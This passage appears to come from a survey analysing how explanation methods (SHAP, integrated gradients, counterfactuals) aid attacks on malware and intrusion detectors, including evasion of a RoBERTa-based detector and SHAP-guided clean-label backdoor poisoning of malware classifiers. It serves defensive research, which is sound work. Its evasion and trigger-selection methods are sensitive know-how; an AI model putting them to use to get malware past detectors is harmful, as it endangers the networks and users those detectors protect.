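With the best surrogate, however, a random order did almost as well as an explanation, needing 4.1 changes instead of 3.5. With the other surrogates the random attack did far worse, which accounts for nearly all of the explanations' apparent advantage. It isn't obvious why different training data should hurt a random order so much, since the order doesn't depend on the surrogate. The target also changed, because in the second and third rows each side trained on half of the data. Rosenberg and colleagues take the gap as proof that explanations are powerful in realistic conditions. They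 may be right, but the gap is weak support because the random baseline changed so much for unclear reasons.

All four explainers also gave nearly identical results, which is surprising because explainers often disagree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared pairs of model-and-explainer combinations on four intrusion datasets and found mean rank correlations of only 0.26 to 0.31. On one neural network, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14. One likely reason for the similar results on EMBER is that few features were safe to change, so attackers with different rankings made much the same changes.

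*Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) built on this work with an explanation-guided framework for testing how robust malware detectors are. Aryal and colleagues also built on it in 2024, returning to detectors that read raw bytes.

### A language model that reads function names

Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) describe the most recent attack on malware detection in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*. A control-flow graph shows which parts of a program can pass control to which others. They flattened each program's graph into a list of 16 function names and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the lists. The classifier was about 95% accurate on both a dataset of 9,579 files and one of 148,277.

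The attacker in this experiment has full access to the model. Integrated gradients assigns a number to each fragment of a function name, and adding up the fragments gives an attribution for the whole name. The attacker replaces every name that has a positive attribution, meaning that it pushed the verdict towards malicious, with a made-up name of an external function. If the model still says malicious, they explain the new list and repeat, up to a set number of rounds. For some samples no name has a positive attribution, so there is nothing to replace and the attack fails. Wheeler and colleagues report success rates with and without these samples, averaged over three trials on up to 2,500 malicious programs each:

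| Maximum rounds | Small dataset, all samples | Small dataset, changeable samples | Large dataset, all samples | Large dataset, changeable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 61.5% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 99.4% | 69.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 99.7% | 67.4% | 88.2% |

The evasion rates in the paper's conclusion, close to 100% for the small dataset and 94% for the large one, count only samples that could be changed. An attacker may have malware that can't be changed, so the rates across all samples, about 90% and 60 to 70%, are a better summary. Training on more data made the model considerably harder to evade even though its accuracy hardly changed.

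On the large dataset, the attack did worse with five rounds than with three. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that too many changes may start to make the attack less effective. Differences between trials are a more likely cause, because the attack stops at its first success and extra rounds can't undo it. Those differences were large enough for some single-round attacks to succeed only 53% of the time.

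Wheeler and colleagues changed the lists of names without rebuilding any programs, so none of this involved working malware. They argue that an attacker could get the same list by moving functions into an external library, but concede that moving many of them could break the program. Some names would be harder to change than others. The most common ones in the small dataset include the program's entry point and standard Windows functions, which the attacker didn't write.

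They also did not compare the attack with one that replaced the same number of names at random. With only 16 names in the input, replacing every positively attributed name could change much of it. The comparison would show whether the model was reacting to the loss of those particular names or just to a list full of names absent from its training data.

### Attacks on real traffic

The most realistic experiments on networks are by Okada and colleagues (2025). They trained a small neural network on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network attacks, and fine-tuned it on traffic from their own test network. They then attacked it with password guessing against a file server and with cross-site scripting, in which the attacker gets a web page to run their script. Siqueira, Lui and colleagues (2025) later adapted the method for hospital networks in *Minimal but Lethal*.

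They explained the malicious flows that the detector had missed, rather than those it had caught, to see what had made them look benign. They then picked one of the highest-ranked features, choosing one that differed between missed and caught flows and had little effect on other features, and altered the real traffic to shift it. When they had full access to the model and used integrated gradients, 95.7% of the password-guessing traffic and 100% of the scripting traffic got past the detector. They also checked that the altered attacks still worked, which researchers in this area had often failed to do.

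In a second version, they replaced integrated gradients with KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, which needs only the detector's scores. The evasion rates were the same. Against another detector, trained on the TON_IoT dataset, both attacks succeeded every time.

Okada and colleagues call this version black-box, but it requires a lot of access. KernelSHAP scores many copies of each input with different subsets of features swapped for background values. They report evasion rates but not query counts, so it is unclear how many queries the attack needs. The bigger difficulty is probably that most of these copies match no real flow, so an outsider who can only send traffic could not submit them. The attacker also has to know which of their earlier attacks went undetected. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often can't see scores at all.

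It is also unclear how much the ranking contributed. For the scripting attack on the TON_IoT detector, the researchers could not usefully change the top two features, the protocol and the state of the connection. They instead changed the connection's duration, which KernelSHAP had ranked fifth, and evaded detection on every flow. The tenth-ranked feature might have worked as well. They did not compare their attack with any other method, which they list as a limitation.

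### One packet field against random choice

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison. It used InSDN, a dataset recorded on a virtual testbed for software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how traffic moves. The detector is a convolutional neural network that reads six fields from each of the first ten packets of a flow, 60 numbers in all, and scores above 99.9% on the usual accuracy measures.

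They ran DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on 100 malicious flows that the detector had caught, and took the median importance of each field. The most important field was the time-to-live of the fourth packet, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. The window size and the direction of the second packet came next. The attacker tries these three fields one at a time, raising or lowering the value in whole steps until the verdict changes. The comparison attack does the same with three fields picked at random.

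Choosing fields at random evaded the detector with 54 of the original 100 flows. The 94% in the paper's abstract comes from a different set of 100 flows, which were not used in the explanation. Changing the fourth packet's time-to-live was enough for 94 of them, and changing the second and third fields did not help with the other six. The finding therefore carried over to new traffic from the same testbed, so an attacker could explain one batch of flows and reuse the answer on another. The comparison with random choice is less exact because the two rates describe different flows.

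The results of the random attack also show roughly how much effort the explanation saved. Mangiacapre and colleagues print the success rate for every field in every packet. Averaged over all 60 fields, it is about 24.5%. If tries on different fields were independent, three random picks would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.245)^3 \approx 0.57$$

which is close to the 54% they measured. By the same formula, ten random picks would reach 94%. This is a rough estimate, because each field's rate comes from only a handful of flows. It suggests that the explanation replaced about ten guesses, which is a real saving against a product that blocks suspicious senders but a small one for an attacker who, as in this experiment, holds the model.

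SHAP ranked fields by how much the detector relied on them to reach its verdicts on these flows, which was an imperfect guide to which changes would reverse those verdicts. Packet direction was among the most important fields, but changing it never altered a verdict. TCP flags, which control a connection, had only marginal importance, yet changing them in the fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth packet reversed the verdict every time.

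Mangiacapre and colleagues changed the detector's input values directly and did not send altered packets. They kept each value within its legal range, but the second packet in an ordinary TCP connection is the server's reply, so the attacker would have no direct control over its window size or time-to-live.

### Quirks of the test network

Mangiacapre and colleagues looked into why time-to-live mattered so much and found that the fourth packet usually had a value of 128, a common starting value, in benign flows but never in malicious ones. Attacks don't require a particular time-to-live, so the difference most likely comes from the machines that generated the traffic and the routes between them. A detector can then get nearly perfect scores by recognising the machines. Attack traffic from another lab might well have the value 128.

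The value had to rise well above 128 before the verdict changed, so the attack didn't work by copying benign traffic either. The authors see this as a degree of robustness, since small changes had no effect. But the attack may also have pushed the value into a range where the network had seen few examples and its output was more or less arbitrary.

The hospital data used by Siqueira and colleagues has a similar problem. One machine in the testbed produced all the benign traffic, and another produced all the malicious traffic. The researchers removed the source's hardware address for this reason, but kept the source port. SHAP then ranked the source port as the best feature to change for spoofing attacks. Operating systems normally pick the source port more or less arbitrarily for each connection, so it is unlikely to be a good indicator of spoofing in general.

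Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) give a more general account in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. They call a feature non-robust if it is important to the model and small changes to it change the score a lot. Their attack succeeded less often as they removed these features from a detector, and eventually it barely worked. Detectors they trained only on non-robust features were still highly accurate, so an accurate detector may have learned little about attacks.

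One of their examples is the total time between a sender's packets. They divided its range into 14 equal groups and found that the malicious flows all fell into one group, while the benign flows were spread over all 14. Almost any change to an attack's timing therefore moves it into a region where the detector has seen only benign traffic. One would expect this pattern if a single tool generated every attack in the dataset.

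Okada and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps before training, because detectors tend to use them as shortcuts. But they fine-tuned on benign and malicious traffic they generated in their own lab, using one tool for the password guessing, so other shortcuts may have remained.

Because of these artefacts, the reported rates are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on detectors trained on more varied traffic. The attacks still matter, because commercial training data has quirks of its own and attributions are good at finding them. In Nadeem and colleagues' tutorial, for example, SHAP showed that a botnet detector relied on the start time of each flow. An attacker who finds such a quirk in a real product can use it until the vendor retrains the detector. It is not known whether products have quirks as glaring as InSDN's, and experiments on InSDN can't answer that question.

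### Comparisons with stronger attacks

Siqueira and colleagues ran a rare comparison with a strong attack that uses no explanations. HopSkipJump needs only the detector's verdicts. It finds a point on the decision boundary, estimates the direction of the boundary from nearby queries, and moves along it to bring the altered input closer to the original. Against their boosted tree detector it evaded with every sample of both attack types. The SHAP-guided attack, which changed a single feature, evaded with every data-alteration sample and, according to the text, 93% of the spoofing samples. (The confusion matrix they print shows 205 of 240, or 85%, and the detector had already missed 66 of those before anyone changed anything.)

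So the attacker with full access and an explanation did no better than the one who saw only verdicts. Siqueira and colleagues stress that the SHAP-guided attack changed one feature while HopSkipJump changed many. That could be a considerable advantage in practice, since many of those features may be beyond an attacker's control. But HopSkipJump's changes were tiny, while the SHAP-guided attack had to move its one feature by about a third of a standard deviation for data alteration and nine-tenths for spoofing. The researchers altered only feature values, so it is unclear which attack would be easier to carry out with real packets.

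Zhang and colleagues' 2024 attack requires no contact with the target. The attacker trains several kinds of model as a joint surrogate, selects non-robust features, and searches for changes to those features alone. Across ten detectors, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on average, compared with about 46% for the best of five other attacks, which used a generative network. The attacks also used different surrogates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature selection. Switching the selection on and off is a more useful test. With a joint surrogate, selection raised the share of altered flows that also fooled the target by about 30% on average. With a single neural network as surrogate, it made little difference against classical detectors, though it helped against two anomaly detectors. The selection combines a Shapley-style importance score with a direct test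 of sensitivity, so the attribution may not account for all of the gain.

Their explanation for why this helps is that altered flows transfer between two models when the models share non-robust features. In one comparison, the success rate was 35% when the feature sets had an overlap of 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 92% when the overlap was 0.5. Concentrating on features that would be important to most models should avoid wasting effort on features that matter only to the surrogate.

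An experiment from September 2026 isolates the attribution better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, start with a universal perturbation, meaning one fixed change that the attacker applies to every flow. They weight it by integrated gradients so that more of it falls on the most influential features, then scale it back to its original size:

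$$u = p \odot \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad p' = \varepsilon\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}$$

Here *p* is the original perturbation, *a* is the list of average attributions, and ε is the permitted size. The rest of the attack is unchanged. The weighting improved the attack by about 10% when ε was small, made little difference in the middle of the range, and helped again when ε was large. This is probably the cleanest comparison available, but it is slightly biased towards the explanation. The procedure computes both versions and keeps whichever evades more often, so attributions that made the attack worse would rarely show up in the results. The attacker also has full access to the model and changes only features.

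Outside malware and intrusion detection, *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage over a baseline attack. These models judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. Attacks that used an explainer to choose which instructions to target succeeded more often than the baseline in almost every test. They usually made a comparable number of changes, although in one case they inserted 152 instructions, compared with 83.5 for the baseline.

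The comparisons suggest that attributions help most when the attacker can make only small changes or must rely on a surrogate. When the attacker has full access and can change many features, other attacks do about as well. An attacker may not need an explainer to choose features. Ennaji and colleagues pick sensitive traffic features by looking for abrupt shifts in the data and causal links between features, without using the target detector. None of these studies compared SHAP with that kind of selection on the same detector and under the same limits.

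### Where the attackers got their explanations

In all of these experiments, the attacker computed the explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues explained a surrogate model, and Okada and colleagues' second attack built explanations from scores. Both Wheeler and colleagues and Mangiacapre and colleagues had access to the detector itself. Siqueira and colleagues imagine an insider who leaks the model and its training data, which would be enough to run almost any attack in the literature.

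Mangiacapre and colleagues present their work as a warning about what could happen if attackers gained access to explanations. Their experiment doesn't test that, because their attacker already has the network internals that DeepSHAP needs to compute explanations. A vendor could not have stopped any of these attacks by removing all explanations from its product. Oksuz and colleagues make the same point about privacy attacks in their 2026 review, where they explain that cleaning up a released explanation doesn't protect against an attacker who can derive one from predictions.

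An exposed explanation might still help an attacker who has no access to the model, its scores or a surrogate. Suppose a product built on the InSDN detector printed "unusual time-to-live" in its alerts, without naming a packet. This would narrow the attacker's choice from 60 fields to ten. In the random attack, changes to time-to-live worked about 63% of the time on average across the ten packets. At that rate, at least one of two guesses would succeed with probability 1 − 0.37², or about 86%, compared with 43% for two guesses among all 60 fields. The attacker would still have to find the right value, and could not set the field in packets that the server sends.

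## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A feature attribution ranks features but gives no values for them, so the attackers in the last section had to try different values until the verdict changed. A counterfactual explanation supplies both the features to change and the values that would change the verdict. This helps an attacker only if they can build a file with those values that still works as malware.

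### The same search under two names

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$ by solving

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $y'$ is the score the explainer is aiming for, and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The explainer raises λ, the penalty for missing the target score, until the result is close enough. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers from 2016, instead looks for the smallest change δ that reverses the verdict:

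$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sign}\,f(x+\delta) \neq \mathrm{sign}\,f(x)$$

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples both come from searching for the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Wachter and colleagues described the output of DeepFool, an algorithm for generating adversarial examples, as "a counterfactual by a different name".

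Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. Take a linear score with weights $w$, a target score of 0 and Euclidean distance (squared in the counterfactual problem). The solutions are then

$$\delta_{\text{adversarial}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\frac{\lambda f(x)}{1+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

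The counterfactual and the adversarial example change the input in the same direction, but the counterfactual stops slightly short of the decision boundary. This gap disappears as λ grows, and it is smaller for inputs that start near the boundary. For a neural network, this holds only to the extent that the network is close to linear around the input.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared counterfactual and adversarial methods on income, credit and bail data. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and correlated the rankings. The average correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, such as two that follow gradients, and between 0.63 and 0.86 for methods of different types. They had no security data. They also allowed every method to change every feature, including age, which made the comparison fair but removed the restrictions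 that matter most for malware.

The choice of distance matters too. The toy detector's file scores 3.1, and these are the nearest points with a score of 0 if features can take fractional values between 0 and 1:

| Feature | Original file | Nearest by Euclidean distance | Nearest by Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 1 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Opens a socket at start | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Writes to the startup folder | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
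| Validly signed | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Has version information | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Minimizing Euclidean distance spreads the change over all five features. Minimizing Manhattan distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes, concentrates it on two. Wachter and colleagues prefer a version of Manhattan distance because people can understand a short list of changes more easily. A malware author would also prefer a short list, since each change takes work. But a program is either packed or not, so packing values of 0.55 and 0.7 don't describe real files. Rounding either answer to whole numbers gives the original file with a signature added, which scores 0.6 and is still classified as malicious, so the search has to be restricted to whole changes from the start.

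Wachter and colleagues also divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. The deviation of a yes-or-no feature is zero whenever more than half of the files share a value, so the formula would divide by zero. An attacker would probably ignore this measure anyway and weight each feature by how hard it is to change.

### Four premises, tested on the toy detector

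The argument that a counterfactual for a detected file is a ready-made evasion has four premises:

1. The counterfactual gets a benign verdict.
2. The altered file is still malicious.
3. The attacker can make the change to a real file.
4. The attacker sees the counterfactual.

If all four are true, the explainer has done the attacker's work. The table lists the four pairs of changes that clear the toy file, followed by the three-change version from the last section:

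| Changes to the file | New score | Needs a valid signature | Loses the startup write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign it and remove the packing | −1.4 | Yes | No |
| Sign it and remove the startup write | −0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Sign it and remove the socket | −0.4 | Yes | No |
| Remove the packing and the startup write | −0.4 | No | Yes |
| Remove the packing and the socket, and add version information | −0.3 | No | No |

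Every row meets the first premise. The three pairs that include a signature fail the third premise unless the attacker can buy or steal a certificate. The remaining pair removes the startup write. If the malware needs that write, the altered file may no longer be much of a threat, in which case the second premise fails.

Only the three-change version suits an attacker who has no certificate and needs the startup write. An explainer that returns the closest counterfactual would never return that version for this file, because all four pairs of changes are closer.

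A software company whose installer the detector has wrongly blocked, however, can get a certificate legitimately, so "sign it and remove the packing" is good advice. Research on counterfactuals for loans and similar decisions calls advice actionable if the person can carry it out. Explainers usually account for this by holding constant features, such as age, that nobody can change. In security, the developer and the attacker would need different lists of fixed features, but the explainer has no information about which of them is asking.

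A counterfactual that the classifier scores as benign may also be labeled malicious once the attacker rebuilds the file. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that changes to a program have side effects on other features. Signing the file and removing the socket leaves a margin of only 0.4, so a side effect that added 0.5 to the score would make the classifier label the file malicious again. Signing and unpacking the file leaves a margin of 1.4. An attacker therefore has a reason to prefer a counterfactual well inside the benign region, even if another is closer to the original file.

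### Does the altered input have to be misclassified?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ even though the same search can produce both. His example is a perfect image classifier. It still has counterfactuals, because for any picture of a 3 there is some closest picture that it classifies as a 9. But that picture does show a 9, so the classification is correct and the picture is not an adversarial example. A perfect classifier therefore has none.

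He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. He adds a smaller difference. A counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, since otherwise it may list changes that played no part in the new verdict. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. In his definitions:

- $c$ is a counterfactual to $x$ if $d(c, x)$ is minimal subject to $f(c) \neq f(x)$.
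- $a$ is an adversarial to $x$ if $d(a, x) < \epsilon$, $f(a) \neq f(x)$ and $f(a)$ differs from the true label of $a$.

In these definitions, $f$ stands for the verdict, whereas in the formulas above it stands for the score. His loan example shows the difference between a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. An applicant could earn €5,000 more a year and pay off a loan, which would make her a better risk. She could also claim to own two more pets than she does, if the model rewards pets and the bank doesn't check. Version information is the toy detector's equivalent of the pets, because anyone can add it without changing what the program does. Similarly, *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes a script detector that recognises malware by its variable names, which an attacker can change without making the script less harmful.

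Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, take the opposite view, that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They ask why the same calculation seems to explain a loan decision but only baffles people when applied to an image. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that attacks on images use unsuitable distance measures and produce images that could not really occur. Browne and Swift reject the first suggestion because other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is about as small a number of changes as possible. They reject the second because adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They argue that the loan explanation makes sense to people because income means something to them, whereas the redness of one pixel does not.

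Browne and Swift give a good account of when a counterfactual helps an analyst. An analyst can make sense of a counterfactual for DREBIN, which reads permissions and web addresses, but would learn little from a list of altered bytes for MalConv. Whether the changes make sense matters much less to an attacker, who can have a program write the bytes without understanding why they work. If Browne and Swift are right, counterfactuals for detectors that read raw data could be useful to attackers even if they are useless to defenders.

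Freiesleben's condition is the important one for evasion because it is the second premise of the argument, but it needs one adjustment. He assigns the true label to the feature vector, although malicious and harmless programs can share a vector. The toy detector's counterfactual describes a signed, unpacked program that opens a socket and writes to the startup folder. A chat program fits that description, and so does spyware with a stolen certificate. The vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether the counterfactual is an adversarial example. It is one if a malware author builds it from malware, but if it describes the chat program, the detector's verdict is correct.

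The same point limits the thought experiment about the perfect classifier. If a malicious and a benign program have the same features, any detector that reads only those features will misclassify at least one of them, so it cannot be perfect.

Freiesleben also explains why searches for the closest alternative usually find misclassified images. An image has so many pixels that the training data cover only a tiny part of the space, and real examples of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different verdict is therefore likely to lie in a region with almost no training data, where the model's verdicts are unreliable. This problem is less common with low-dimensional data such as loan applications. Malware detection with EMBER's 2,381 features is more like image classification in this respect, so the nearest counterfactual to a piece of malware is probably more often a mistake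 by the detector than a description of benign software. That should help attackers, but it may be impossible to build a program with those features.

Some explainers are designed to avoid this by keeping counterfactuals plausible, meaning similar to real data. One method that Pawelczyk and colleagues studied trains a generative model on the data and searches among the inputs it can produce. They proved that this method has the same objective as a published attack if both use the same generative model and every feature can be changed. A plausible counterfactual is easier to turn into a real file, which helps the attacker. But if it closely resembles real benign files, a program that fits it is also more likely to be benign. Freiesleben notes this tension between realism and misclassification.

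### Counterfactuals for network attacks

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested counterfactual explainers on three public datasets of network attacks. They wanted to help defenders, but their results also show how often the first and third premises hold. They trained a neural network on each dataset and used several explainers to search for versions of 1,000 attack flows that it would classify as benign. Their own explainer uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, and guides it towards records that are classified as benign and stay close to the original flow.

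The table shows the share of attack flows for which an explainer found at least one valid counterfactual, followed by the average number of features it changed:

| Explainer | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0%, 6.5 changed | 0%, 6.3 changed | 0%, 32.9 changed |
| DiCE, random changes | 99%, 33.2 changed | 4%, 3.8 changed | 100%, 3.6 changed |
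| VCNet, generative | 97%, 34.0 changed | 97%, 20.2 changed | 93%, 30.0 changed |
| Diffusion model, faster version | 100%, 17.9 changed | 99%, 16.3 changed | 100%, 30.7 changed |

So even the assumption that a counterfactual gets a benign verdict can be false. The zeros for Wachter and colleagues' method are surprising, because simple gradient attacks solve nearly the same problem and evaded El-Mahmoud and colleagues' intrusion detectors more than half the time. The most likely cause is the public implementation or its settings, rather than detectors that are hard to fool. The diffusion model does far better, but it generates several counterfactuals per flow, apparently ten, and the table counts a success if at least one of them gets a benign verdict. On CIC-DDoS-2019, an average of only 3.9 counterfactuals per flow got one.

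An attacker would struggle to use most of these counterfactuals. The diffusion model changed about half of the features or more on every dataset. DiCE's result on CIC-IDS-2017 would be the most useful to an attacker, because DiCE found a valid counterfactual for every flow and changed fewer than four features on average. It did much worse on the other two datasets.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu print one attack flow from CIC-DDoS-2019 with five of its counterfactuals. The original flow has two packets of about 581 bytes, sent within 3 microseconds. All five counterfactuals have one packet, a duration of 1 microsecond and a rate of 0.04 packets per second. One packet in a microsecond is a million packets per second, so none of the five could be a real flow. Two of them also have a longest packet of 0 bytes but a total of 77,926 bytes sent. The detector classified three of the five as benign,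 including one of these two.

They judge plausibility with an outlier score, which compares each counterfactual with its neighbours in the data, and the diffusion models score well on it. The printed flow shows that a good average score doesn't guarantee that the numbers in a record are consistent. These counterfactuals would also weaken the attack if someone could send them, because a flood works by sending a lot of data and a single empty packet carries almost none.

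### What a filtering rule would tell an attacker

Each counterfactual describes one flow, so Galwaduge and Samarabandu combined many of them into rules for a whole type of attack. To simulate a new threat, they left the attack type out of the detector's training data, then generated counterfactuals for its flows. They trained a decision tree to separate the attack flows from the counterfactuals and kept the paths that led to almost purely benign groups. Each path is a rule made of limits on a few features.

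One rule for an attack type called "Analysis" specifies a range of connection states, a single protocol, and a maximum of about 2.6 million bits per second for traffic coming back from the target. Galwaduge and Samarabandu suggest that defenders could use such rules to filter packets. They say in the abstract that the rules filter out attack traffic effectively, but they did not measure this and call it out of scope in their discussion.

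The limits describe benign traffic, so a defender can treat a flow outside them as suspicious, and an attacker can use them as target values. They are more useful to an attacker than a single counterfactual because any value within them works and one rule covers every flow of that type. If a network used the rule as its filter, an attacker who knew the rule could check each flow against it without sending anything.

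The rules are an imperfect guide to evasion, though. The decision tree learned the difference between the attack flows and the counterfactuals, and it only approximates the detector. A flow could meet every condition and the detector could still classify it as malicious. The attacker also can't directly set the rate at which the target replies. The rules refer to protocols and connection states in UNSW-NB15 by code numbers, so a reader needs to know the coding.

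A rule for a second attack, a flood that uses the directory protocol LDAP, fails in a different way. It requires a protocol number above 3 and no higher than 11, which in practice means TCP, and at least one acknowledgement. These floods normally use UDP because it lets a sender forge the victim's address, so that servers reply to the victim. A sender with a forged address can't normally complete the handshake that begins a TCP connection. An attacker who followed the rule would probably get past the filter with a flood that no longer worked. Because this rule depends on something the attack needs, it is fairly safe to reveal, and much safer than a rule based on incidental properties of the attacker's tool.

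Galwaduge and Samarabandu also derived a rule for the LDAP flood from ordinary benign training data instead of counterfactuals. It has two conditions, a minimum average gap between packets and a maximum size for the smallest packet. They consider it less informative because it could apply to many kinds of flood. An attacker might well find it easier to satisfy, because senders control the size and timing of their packets.

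### Attackers who hold the model and attackers who read the answer

The fourth premise, that the attacker sees the counterfactual, always holds when the attacker computes it. But an attacker who can query or copy the model doesn't need an explainer, because they can search for an evasion directly and exclude changes they can't make. With the toy detector, they would keep the signature and the startup write fixed and try all eight combinations of the other three features. Freiesleben similarly argues that an explanation from a surrogate is questionable because it may misdescribe the real model, but an attacker only cares whether the altered input works.

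An exposed counterfactual matters more to an attacker who could not have run the search for it themselves. Nadeem and colleagues count automated agents, including malware itself, among the adversaries who might use explanations. A counterfactual with exact values would suit an automated attacker better than a ranking of features, because a program can apply the values without interpreting them.

Repeated answers can help an attacker even when the first one doesn't. Suppose a product lists every counterfactual that ties for closest. The attacker submits the toy file and gets the four pairs of changes, none of which they can make in full. They remove the packing anyway and submit the result, which scores 1.1. Adding a signature or removing the startup write would now be enough to clear the file, but they can do neither. They remove the socket as well, and the score falls to 0.1. The third reply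 lists three single changes, including adding version information, which they can do.

A product that showed only one counterfactual each time might never reveal this. Wachter and colleagues favour offering several, and Galwaduge and Samarabandu value variety because it gives analysts different views of an attack. Variety also makes it more likely that one of the counterfactuals suits the attacker.

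A counterfactual can also become outdated before someone finishes acting on it. Freiesleben points out that by the time a loan applicant has raised her salary, she is older and the bank may be using a different model. Vendors also retrain detectors, so a counterfactual that takes weeks to carry out may no longer work. Adding text or renaming variables takes only minutes, so retraining protects best against changes that were already difficult.

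Counterfactuals may still be useful to an attacker who can't carry them out. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) used counterfactuals to copy security models, and an attacker could search such a copy for changes that they can carry out.

There is much less evidence that attackers can turn counterfactuals into working malware. Pawelczyk and colleagues changed records about people, and Galwaduge and Samarabandu changed records of flows, so neither study had a program to run. Rosenberg and colleagues altered real Windows programs, but they used attributions instead of counterfactuals to guide the changes. In a direct test, an attacker would see only the counterfactuals that a product displays, rebuild the malware, check that it still works and resubmit it. The test would also need a second attacker who can make the same changes but sees only verdicts, because trial and error would quickly find the toy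 file's usable version among just eight combinations.

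## Choosing backdoor triggers with feature attributions

The attacks described so far target a detector that the vendor has already trained. An attacker who can get files into the training data can instead plant a backdoor, so that the next version of the detector classifies any malware carrying a certain trigger as benign. The trigger must be a combination of feature values that the detector will learn easily, and SHAP is one way to find it.

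### Why the attacker submits harmless programs

A vendor may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector. Benign programs are especially hard to cover, because customers run custom software, old versions of popular programs and code from many compilers. Vendors therefore often buy files from threat feeds. The conference talk *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives VirusTotal and ReversingLabs as examples, and both depend largely on files that users submit.

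Antivirus engines then label the files. In EMBER, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it, and as benign only if none did. If an attacker submitted malware containing the trigger, the engines would probably flag it and the detector would learn to associate the trigger with malware. The attacker therefore adds the trigger to harmless programs, which the engines correctly label benign. After the vendor retrains the detector, the attacker puts the same trigger into malware.

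This clean-label poisoning is hard to find because the labels are correct. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), auditing labels helps against mislabelled samples but not against samples whose labels are plausible. Correct labels also make the attack harder to carry out, because a harmless program's other features are usually enough for a detector to classify it as benign without learning the trigger.

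A detector learns a backdoor trigger more easily if the trigger is rare in the training data. Suppose a combination of values occurs in 100 training files, half of them malicious, and the attacker adds 6,000 benign files that contain it. Then 99% of the files with that combination are benign, and the detector can learn to treat it as a sign that a file is benign. If the combination had occurred in 100,000 files, the same 6,000 additions would have raised the benign share only from 50% to 53%.

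### Adding up SHAP values

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, presented in 2021, Giorgio Severi and three co-authors looked for good triggers by adding up SHAP values over a whole dataset. They ranked each feature *i* by one of two totals:

$$\text{signed total} = \sum_x \phi_i(x), \qquad \text{absolute total} = \sum_x |\phi_i(x)|$$

A large negative signed total means the feature mostly pushes files towards a benign verdict. The absolute total measures how much the detector relies on the feature in either direction. In the toy detector, packing has an attribution of 1.0 in packed files and −1.0 in the others. If half the files are packed, the signed total is zero, although packing is one of the most important features. This cancellation happens for every feature of a linear detector if the averages come from the same files. The signed total can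 therefore rank features only if the model is more complicated or the averages come from different files.

The attacker must also choose a value for each feature. The researchers allowed only values found in real benign files. One option was to take the rarest. Another was to take the value *v* with the lowest score on this formula, where $c_v$ is the number of files that have it:

$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x:\,x_i=v} |\phi_i(x)|$$

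The formula was meant to select values that were common but had little effect on the verdict, since the detector should be undecided there. But the sum of absolute attributions also grows with the number of files that contain the value, $c$. If the average absolute attribution is $a$, the score is $1/c + ac$, which is lowest at $c = 1/\sqrt{a}$. When $a$ is 0.01, a value that occurs in about ten files gets the lowest score. So unless the attributions are tiny, selecting the lowest score also favours rare values.

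The independent strategy takes the features with the largest absolute totals and chooses a value for each one separately, so the combination can be very odd. Once a trigger had three or four features, no real file in the data had the same combination of values. One tested trigger included an operating system version above 38,000, which no release of Windows has ever had.

The combined strategy builds a trigger that some real benign programs already have. It picks the feature whose signed attributions add up to the most benign total, then a common value of that feature that also leans benign. It discards every file without that value, recalculates the totals on the remaining files and picks the next feature. Even when the trigger used 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files matched it. These matches make poisoned files harder to spot, but they also tend to reduce how much the poisoning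 changes the detector's predictions for files with the trigger.

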